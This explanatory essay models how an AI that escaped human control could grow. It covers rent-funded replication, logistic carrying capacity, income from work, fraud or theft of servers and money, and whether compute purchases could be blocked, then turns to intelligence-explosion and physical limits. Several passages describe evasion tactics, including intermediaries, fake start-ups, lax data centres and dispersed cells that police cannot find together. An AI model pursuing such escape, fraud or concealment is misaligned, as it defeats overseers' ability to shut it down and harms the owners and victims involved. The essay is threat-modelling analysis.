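In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The table applies both prices to models of three sizes.

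| Model | H100s needed | Hourly rent at $2.74 | Hourly rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $5.48 | $7.06 |
| An AGI that fits on one ordinary AI server | 8 | $21.92 | $28.24 |
| A model with 10 terabytes of weights | 160 | $438.40 | $564.80 |

The first row agrees with *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for that model and $1 to $2 an hour for a smaller one running on a single A100.

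The last row uses a rough calculation by Wijk, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He imagined a very large model split across 20 servers, joined by an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second. He estimated that the connection would limit the model to about 15,000 tokens per second and leave the chips 75 to 80 per cent idle, but concluded that the arrangement would probably work. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the tokens would cost about $8 per million. A company that kept the same chips twice as busy would pay half as much per token, so an AI limited to scattered servers would start at a disadvantage.

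An AI that expected to lose its accounts within weeks could not plan around a five-year contract, so it would also miss the discounts for long commitments. One Chinese provider offered H100s on a five-year lease at 14.58 yuan an hour, or about $2 at 7 yuan to the dollar, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Chinese and Western prices are not strictly comparable.

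Rents for Nvidia chips have risen sharply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports increases since January of 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the newer H200. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54 and 143 per cent. The Russian figures may mix two measures, because Asianet Newsable gives 143 per cent as the top of a range for the gap between actual rents and what rents would be if chips lost value steadily. In both reports, even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January.

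Rents rose unevenly, with the H100's falling by about 23 per cent in the first quarter before recovering, according to the Russian report. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200, a more powerful chip, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour by 28 November. An AI with a thin profit margin could go bankrupt because of a market change unrelated to anything it did.

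### Growth by reinvestment

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thinks AI that replicates in the wild gets too little attention. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), he asks whether an AI running on a chip that costs $1 an hour can earn $1 an hour without interruption. If it can, he expects something like exponential growth, followed by a plateau.

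*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the break-even condition in more detail. An agent supports itself if its expected revenue over some period at least equals

C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The agent's costs are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, cryptocurrency transactions, and failed attempts. Failed attempts could be a large cost for an unreliable agent. If customers pay for only one job in three, each payment has to cover the cost of three jobs.

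To turn break-even into growth, let e be what a copy earns per hour, c what it costs per hour, and F the money it must put down before it can start, such as a deposit with the company that owns the server. If all the profit goes into new copies, then

dN/dt = N(e − c)/F.

If e, c and F stay fixed, the population grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69F/(e − c). For example, each copy of an AGI might rent a server with eight H100s for $21.92 an hour, pay a deposit of one week's rent ($3,683), and earn $30 an hour. Its profit would be $8.08 an hour, and the population would double every 13 days.

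But e and c would change as the population grew. More copies would compete for the same jobs, or for the same victims if they lived by fraud, and they would bid against one another for scarce servers. In the simplest case each extra copy lowers everybody's income by a small amount a and raises everybody's rent by a small amount b. Starting from an income of e0 and a rent of c0, the equation becomes

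dN/dt = N(e0 − c0 − (a + b)N)/F.

This is the logistic equation, with a carrying capacity of

K = (e0 − c0)/(a + b).

Expansion now stops when profit disappears, which may happen long before the machines run out. The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that every 100 extra copies cut hourly income by 2 cents and raise hourly rent by 1 cent. The last column compares the result with a world stock of 20 million accelerators.

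| Income per hour at the start | Rent per hour at the start | Early doubling time | Copies at the ceiling | Share of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $21.92 | None: the population shrinks | 0 | 0% |
| $30 | $28.24 | 78 days | 5,900 | 0.2% |
| $30 | $21.92 | 13 days | 26,900 | 1.1% |
| $60 | $21.92 | 3 days | 126,900 | 5.1% |

The ceilings depend on invented numbers, and halving both effects would double them, but the sensitivity to profit does not depend on those numbers. Paying the advertised price instead of the transaction price adds 29 per cent to the rent, but it cuts the profit by 78 per cent, makes the doubling time six times longer and lowers the ceiling by the same 78 per cent. A small profit per copy therefore makes an AI that rents its machines grow slowly and keeps its final population small, whereas little can be inferred about the ceiling of a worm that steals its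 machines from how fast it grows.

At the ceiling of 26,900 copies, the population earns exactly enough to pay its rent and has nothing left for any other goal. Total profit is highest at half that number, about 13,500 copies, where it reaches about $54,000 an hour. A well-coordinated population that wanted money would therefore stop there, while one in which each copy expanded for its own benefit would keep growing to the ceiling. An AGI that valued the copies' work more than the money would have a reason to grow past the most profitable size, and could use savings to exceed the ceiling for a while.

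If a provider closes a copy's account and keeps the deposit, the copy must already have earned that deposit back, or the population shrinks. In the example with a 13-day doubling time, earning it back takes 456 hours, or 19 days. If providers found and closed such accounts after an average of ten days, the population would die out. A copy earning $60 an hour would recover its deposit in four days, and the same providers would be too slow to stop the population from growing.

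### What an AI could earn

An income of $30 or $60 an hour seems modest for a system that can do skilled work. If 20 copies shared the server that rents for $21.92 an hour, each would need to earn only about $1.10 an hour to cover the rent.

There is much less evidence that AI agents can earn money on their own than that they can copy files. In the best-known trial, Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run an automated shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. Even a large profit would be little evidence that an escaped AI could earn money, because the shop had premises, a friendly landlord and a legal owner. Mythos 5 had no such help when it failed to get money for a phone number during Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. That failure suggests that getting a first payment may be harder than doing the work, but the evidence is weak because the model soon found a free alternative.

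When GPT-4 was the leading model, Wijk similarly wrote that most people manage to find jobs and get paid, and that he would have bet strongly on the average person to earn more than the average GPT-4 agent, even with equal access to the infrastructure that helps people find work. Current agents are far more capable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. But an agent that can finish a long task still needs a paying customer and a way to receive payment.

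Receiving payment may be the easier of the two to arrange. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold cryptocurrency in programmable wallets and use it to rent accelerators or hire other agents, without a human sponsor. Private owners would rent out the accelerators through networks that accept cryptocurrency. If such systems become common, an AI will not need a bank account to pay for computing power.

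*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out, however, that an agent with plenty of money in its wallet still runs on a particular machine or through an account tied to somebody's identity, and that whoever shuts down that machine or account can disable the agent. Several copies on different hosts could share the wallet and replace one that was lost, but they would need hosts that did not all apply the same checks.

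Competition is a more serious problem for an escaped AI than payment. A commenter on Segerie's post argued that companies would use AI to run profitable services and expand them long before any AI did so alone. As these companies competed, the price of AI work would fall, the price of computing power would rise, or both, until little profit remained. An escaped AI would have a legal company's costs plus the costs of hiding: intermediaries, lost deposits, short rentals and a limited choice of customers. If the market price of AI work only just covered a legal company's costs, the escaped AI would lose money on every job.

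An escaped AGI would have to compete even with its own developer, which could run an identical model on cheaper machines and sell its work. The AGI might earn more for a time if the developer had not yet released the model, since nobody else could offer the same work. Otherwise it would have to earn money in ways that legal companies avoid, most of which are criminal.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that several AI-assisted criminal campaigns, including voice-clone scams and floods of social media posts from fake accounts, would need little computing power. Ten V100 accelerators, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign studied. According to the paper, nobody has fully proved that models small enough for this hardware can carry out the campaigns.

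Fraud that needs little computing power helps an AI to get started, but it is a poor basis for endless growth. If ten old chips are enough for a fraud, a thousand servers do not bring in proportionately more money, because the number of people left to deceive limits the income. Human criminals can also afford ten old chips and would compete for the same victims. An AI could use its extra machines to invent new frauds or tailor each one more carefully, which would slow the fall in income per machine but not prevent it.

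### Stealing the machines or the money

An AI that steals its computing power pays no rent, so it can make a profit on almost any income. If it took over 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, it would avoid about $526,000 a day in rent. It can even grow with no income as long as its break-ins succeed, and its growth then depends on its reproduction number instead of the reinvestment equation.

If an AGI steals a server's computing power, an owner who could have rented the server out loses $526 a day and has good reason to find out why it is unavailable. If the server would have stood idle, the owner loses only the electricity, about $24 a day if the whole server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A thief therefore does best with idle machines, but there are fewer of them when rents rise because owners can find customers for more of their servers. High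 rents also make theft more attractive and give owners more reason to guard against it. The owner of a neglected television box has little reason to guard its spare computing power, which is worth almost nothing to the owner and very little to an AGI.

An AGI could combine the two routes by stealing money and renting machines with it. It would not have to break into a data centre, and the provider would supply working machines and maintain them. A theft of $1 million would pay for one AGI server for about five years, or about 270 servers for a week, so the number of copies could jump suddenly. Once the money ran out, the number would fall to what the copies' regular income could support, unless they had stolen more by then.

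### Whether anyone could block the purchases

Commenters on Segerie's post debated this combined route. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it would be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop the AI from paying for computing power. He expected escaped AIs of roughly human ability to live on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to shut them down, and to need to improve as fast as the leading developers with far fewer machines. An operation large enough to spend large sums would have to deceive the police and everyone who did business with it, and its copies would become easier to detect as they did more work.

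Ryan Greenblatt, later one of Wijk's co-investigators, doubted that anyone could block the purchases so easily, because blocking them would mean controlling who could buy or rent ordinary eight-H100 servers. Another commenter said they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

Wijk gave the most detailed case for Greenblatt's side. An AI could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries, or get people to set up fake AI start-ups to buy accelerators. If the United States and its allies cracked down, some other country might have looser rules. The AI could house the hardware in data centres that make few checks on their customers, or put small clusters in ordinary office buildings. It could then divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security arrangements, so that the police could not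 find them all in the same way. Wijk thought that none of this required superhuman ability, though much of it would be difficult.

He defended only the claim that roughly human-level AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world tried hard. He did not claim that escaped AIs could take 5 per cent or more of all GPUs (the chips that include accelerators and gaming cards), or compete with a well-funded company. He thought that the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He also did not think that researchers should concentrate on the threat of "somewhat dumb" agents escaping.

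Rental prices show how far apart those two outcomes are. The table uses an assumed price of $2.74 an hour for every accelerator and leaves out the effect of the AI's own demand on that price.

| Operation | Accelerators | Share of 20 million | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells, each with one eight-H100 server | 800 | 0.004% | $19 million |
| 100 cells, each with a 10-terabyte model | 16,000 | 0.08% | $384 million |
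| The 5 per cent that Wijk did not claim | 1 million | 5% | $24 billion |
| The whole stock | 20 million | 100% | $480 billion |

An AI could satisfy Wijk's description with less than a ten-thousandth of the world's accelerators and an annual budget of $19 million. The untracked chips and careless providers he describes might well be enough for that. But nobody could spend $24 billion a year on computing power without dealing with the large cloud companies, and at that scale Ngo's confidence in blocking payments is much more reasonable. Five companies own most of the world's accelerators, and they could refuse a customer whose identity they could not confirm. A front company with real employees and a plausible product could still deceive them, but it would have to explain the source of its money.

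Ngo and Greenblatt also disagreed about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Ngo argued that a world able to agree on a major slowdown could also restrict the escaped AIs. Greenblatt thought cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the developers, because companies have human employees whom a government can find. He guessed that powerful escaped AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. During a slowdown, a small population of escaped AIs could matter a great deal, because the legal companies that had kept its income down and outbid it for machines would no longer be advancing.

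## Growth models and physical limits

An AGI that copied itself every hour could fill all the machines within its reach in about a day. After that, its population could grow only as fast as the ceiling, K, rose. The logistic equation treats K as a constant, but new chips, new power stations and better software all raise it. If K doubles every nine months, a population that has reached it also doubles every nine months, even if each copy could make another within the hour. Yudkowsky and Soares had this slower growth in mind when they wrote of computers appearing "at the speed of industry".

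### How fast the computing stock is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales continue at that pace, the stock of chips in use will grow at about the same rate. Broadcom, which supplies Google's accelerators, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and equal to a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

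Electricity use has grown nearly as fast at the leading developers. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures that Epoch AI collected. Over those two years, the fleet's computing power rose from an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Computing power per watt therefore rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, but OpenAI's demand for power still tripled each year.

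A single developer's fleet of chips can grow faster than the world's stock only for a limited time. If a developer used a tenth of the world's chips and quadrupled its fleet every year while the stock grew 2.5-fold, it would be using every chip within five years. Epoch AI expects growth at the top laboratories to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the stock.

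People drive this expansion because customers pay for what the chips produce. OpenAI's own researchers are heavy users, and Epoch AI estimates that the value of their coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A year at that rate would multiply it by 4,096, and no chip industry could supply that much growth. An AGI outside human control would have to compete for each new chip with companies that had already ordered it.

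Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the growth of chip production would require "dramatic economic changes". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold a year. Together, these rates would make the total computing power purchased grow almost fourfold a year. Chip sales have recently grown much more slowly than that, so the ten-year average for investment probably overstates the present pace.

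If annual spending started at $1 trillion and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's economic output, roughly $120 trillion, in a little over five years. Recent chip sales imply slower growth of about 1.7-fold a year, at which spending would pass that level in under ten years. Growth in spending has to slow long before then. If spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year and only the hardware improved, the computing power added each year would double about every 20 months.

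Some delays would remain even with unlimited money. An accelerator needs fast memory chips, which only a few companies make, and a data centre needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Factories and transmission lines take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises prices at first. Genewein and colleagues note that chips in very large systems may spend more time moving data than calculating, in which case each extra chip adds less than the one before.

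### Software that makes room for more copies

Better software can increase the number of copies that existing chips can run. If a new method halves the arithmetic that a model needs for each token, the same accelerators can run about twice as many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects older studies that measured how quickly such savings arrive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure.

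| What became cheaper | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image-recognition model | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training a language model | 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% range: 5 to 14) |
| Training a model to the level of GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 9 months |
| Running a language model of fixed ability | From late 2021 | 3.6 months |

The last figure is probably too fast, since it measures price, and prices also fell because hardware became cheaper and companies accepted lower profits. The first three leave out improvements made after the main training run. Forethought, a research organisation, settles on six months for both training and running.

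An AGI confined to 200,000 accelerators could run 25,000 copies of itself if each copy needed eight. If the computing power needed per copy halved every six months, the same machines could run 100,000 copies after a year and 800,000 after two and a half years. A similar trend may already be under way. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Better software may account for part of that gap, and chips with faster memory for another part, since a count of 8-bit operations doesn't measure memory speed.

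If hardware doubles every nine months and software efficiency every six, the number of copies that the world could run doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues get the same rate by multiplying their growth rates for investment, hardware and algorithms and rounding the answer down. A decade of this would multiply capacity by 10 billion, so each AI instance running today could become more instances than there are people. That would be very fast growth for any industry, but it is almost 3,000 times slower than a doubling every 54 minutes, the pace of Palisade's chain of rented machines.

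Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever. If it doubled every six months for ten years, a copy that now needs eight accelerators would need less than a thousandth of a high-end phone's computing power. An AGI that small may be possible, but nobody has shown that it is. In a broad survey of algorithms that Forethought cites, close to half of the families had seen essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

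More efficient software may also not lead to more copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers may use the saved computing power for larger models instead, especially in work such as cyber-defence, where the other side is upgrading too. An AGI hiding from such defenders could not safely run many outdated copies of itself.

### Growth that slows down and growth that speeds up

So far the growth rates have been constants. In many stories about AI they rise, because AI improves AI. A simple equation covers both cases:

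dy/dt = y^(1−β).

Here y could be the efficiency of AI software or the number of copies. The growth rate, (dy/dt)/y, is y^(−β). If β is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. As y increases, the growth rate falls if β is positive and rises if β is negative. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is −0.5, for example, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time.

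Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β is zero.

| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Mathematicians call the last entry a singularity. In practice, it is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) describes an example from 1960, when researchers fitted an equation of this kind to world population growth. The equation fitted past data well but predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

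### Whether AI research could feed itself

The sign of β depends on a contest between two forces: AI adds research labour, while each discovery leaves harder ones behind. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) built this contest into a growth model, whose central part Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. It begins with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

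dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−b).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. While humans do the research and their number stays the same, any positive b makes progress slow down.

Now let AI do the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which software uses it, so L = C·A and

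dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−b).

This is the simple growth equation with β = b − λ. On a fixed set of chips, progress speeds up if λ is larger than b. The full theory also includes economic feedback loops, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. These loops push further toward acceleration.

Past growth rates give some indication of which exponent is larger. When humans did the research and efficiency grew at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research labour must have equalled b times the growth rate of efficiency, since otherwise progress would have sped up or slowed down. So λ exceeds b if efficiency grew faster than research labour. Forethought's 2025 report concludes that this was probably true of AI software. If so, AI that could do all AI research might produce far better AI within months, even without new hardware.

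That conclusion is about AI that has replaced human researchers completely, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI ability) × (effect of AI ability on the rate of discovery) > 1,

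with human labour, training chips and other outside inputs held constant. Suppose that the three elasticities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.9, and progress would gradually slow if the outside inputs stopped growing. If AI became more useful to researchers and the last elasticity rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to reach the threshold. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over a ten-point rise, 9 per cent compounds to a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 4 for 15 per cent.

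The estimate rests on engineers' impressions and on a model that its makers describe as very uncertain. It also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. A figure below the threshold does not mean that AI progress is slowing now, because the supply of chips and researchers keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might quickly get better at improving AI benchmarks without getting much better at other work. Such an AI would not necessarily be any better at breaking into data centres or earning money.

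### How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but each new model takes time to design and train. Forethought's 2026 paper calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible even in theory.

If β is −1, then dy/dt = y², and continuous growth from y = 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each last one unit and add y² to y, then y rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first four rounds. It is still finite after every round, and no formula for the size of the improvement could make it infinite.

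To reach infinity by a definite date, the process must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would take forever, whereas rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 of a year and so on would take one year in total. If the rounds shrink fast enough, each improvement can be small, provided that the sum of the improvements has no upper limit.

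The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this sort in 1985. If computers did the research that makes computers faster, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, with a singularity at the end of the fourth year. If no doubling could take less than a month, there would be no singularity, but the growth would still be unmanageable. The computers would be 64 times faster than at the start after four years and about 260,000 times faster after five.

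Forethought considers a floor of this kind very likely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a main training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. The fast steps run out of improvements unless the slow ones are repeated too. Forethought finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then flatten as ability nears some ceiling. Even a tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress each year.

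An AGI's population would grow through three processes that run at different speeds. Copying the model might take under an hour, developing a better one months, and building a chip factory years. Copying would fill the existing machines, and after that the two slower processes would determine how fast the population grew.

### Bottlenecks and the case against an explosion

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automated research could make growth explode. Their work is also the usual source for the main objection, which is that a process moves no faster than its slowest essential part. Amdahl's formula makes the same point about computer programs. In research, the slow part might be experiments. As an illustration, let research output be

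2/(1/X + 1/E),

where X is the amount of thinking, E is the number of experiments, and both start at 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2. No amount of thinking could do more than double it unless the number of experiments also rose.

The limit depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. In a version of the formula with easier substitution, where each term has the exponent 1/4 and the whole is raised to the fourth power, unlimited thinking could raise output 16-fold. Forethought's 2025 report argues that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed set of chips can do more of both. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a better researcher would choose more promising hypotheses and need fewer trials, but they also expect experiments to get larger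 as research advances. They add that developers have no good method of grading work that surpasses human ability, and that an AI cannot reliably improve without some measure of success.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. One is bottlenecks, and another is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the United States fell from over 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

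The figures for chips are less discouraging than they look. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling required only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If twice the computing power meant twice as many AI researchers, each doubling would supply far more labour than the next one needed. In the Jones equation, λ would be about five times b. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking chips from other work. Neither argument accounts for the factories and equipment that chip research also requires, and drug research, where trials on patients take years, is still a good example for Thorstad's argument.

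He also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Forethought's 2026 paper objects that this result can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 50 points a year improves the odds of beating a fixed opponent by a third each year, which is exponential growth. On either scale, it remains unclear whether an AI twice as good at chess would be twice as good at designing its successor.

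Thorstad demands strong evidence for such extraordinary growth, and criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for relying on a single case, the difference between Alan Turing's designs and an ordinary person's. A favourable result at one point on a curve is little evidence about the rest of it. Forethought's 2026 paper makes the same point mathematically, because whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole curve, and no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm it or rule it out. The 9 per cent estimate has the same limitation, since it covers only one recent stretch.

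Thorstad, however, is arguing against an explosion of intelligence, and he is willing to grant that AI may approach human ability. A population of human-level AGIs could become very large through ordinary chip production and software that costs less to run, without the AGIs becoming smarter. His objections about bottlenecks and physical resources also apply to this growth in numbers, but his objection about diminishing gains in intelligence does not.

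### Energy and the limits of physics

Physical limits apply to every version of the claim. The table starts from an assumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity used by all data centres in 2025. It shows how many doublings it would take to reach some much larger figures, and how long those doublings would take at the pace of recent chip sales and at a far slower pace.

| Energy per year | Doublings from 485 TWh | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 5 years |
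|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity output, about 31,000 TWh | 6 | 4.5 years | 30 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth, about 1.5 billion TWh | 22 | 16.5 years | 110 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 53 | 40 years | 265 years |

Data-centre electricity use will at first grow more slowly than chip sales, because chips are becoming more efficient and AI accounts for only part of that use. At the 670 watts per H100-equivalent implied by figures in The Decoder, 20 million of them running constantly would use about 117 TWh a year, a quarter of all data-centre electricity. These two factors delay the ceiling by a few doublings at most.

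Heat would become a problem well before data centres needed all the sunlight. If the power came from nuclear plants or fossil fuels, about 15 doublings would release enough heat to warm the planet roughly as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar power would avoid most of this, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but the panels would need land that people use for other things.

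More efficient chips could do more with the same energy, but physics limits that too. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must turn at least

kT ln 2

of energy into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. This is the Landauer limit, and at room temperature it comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 does around 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so at 670 watts each operation uses about 3 × 10^−13 joules, or 100 million times the limit for a single bit. An operation erases many bits, however. If it erases 100, chips could at best become about a million times more efficient, which is another 20 doublings.

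A computer that erased almost no data could in principle use less energy than this limit implies, and a colder computer would need less energy to erase each bit, although cooling takes energy. Without such machines, the 22 doublings of energy and 20 of efficiency allow 42 doublings of computing power on Earth. At one doubling every nine months, that growth would end after 31.5 years.

Far more energy is available beyond Earth, but an expanding civilisation could not keep increasing the amount it collects exponentially. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. A population that had filled a sphere 1,000 light years in radius would need at least another 260 years to double its volume, and at least 327 more to double it again.
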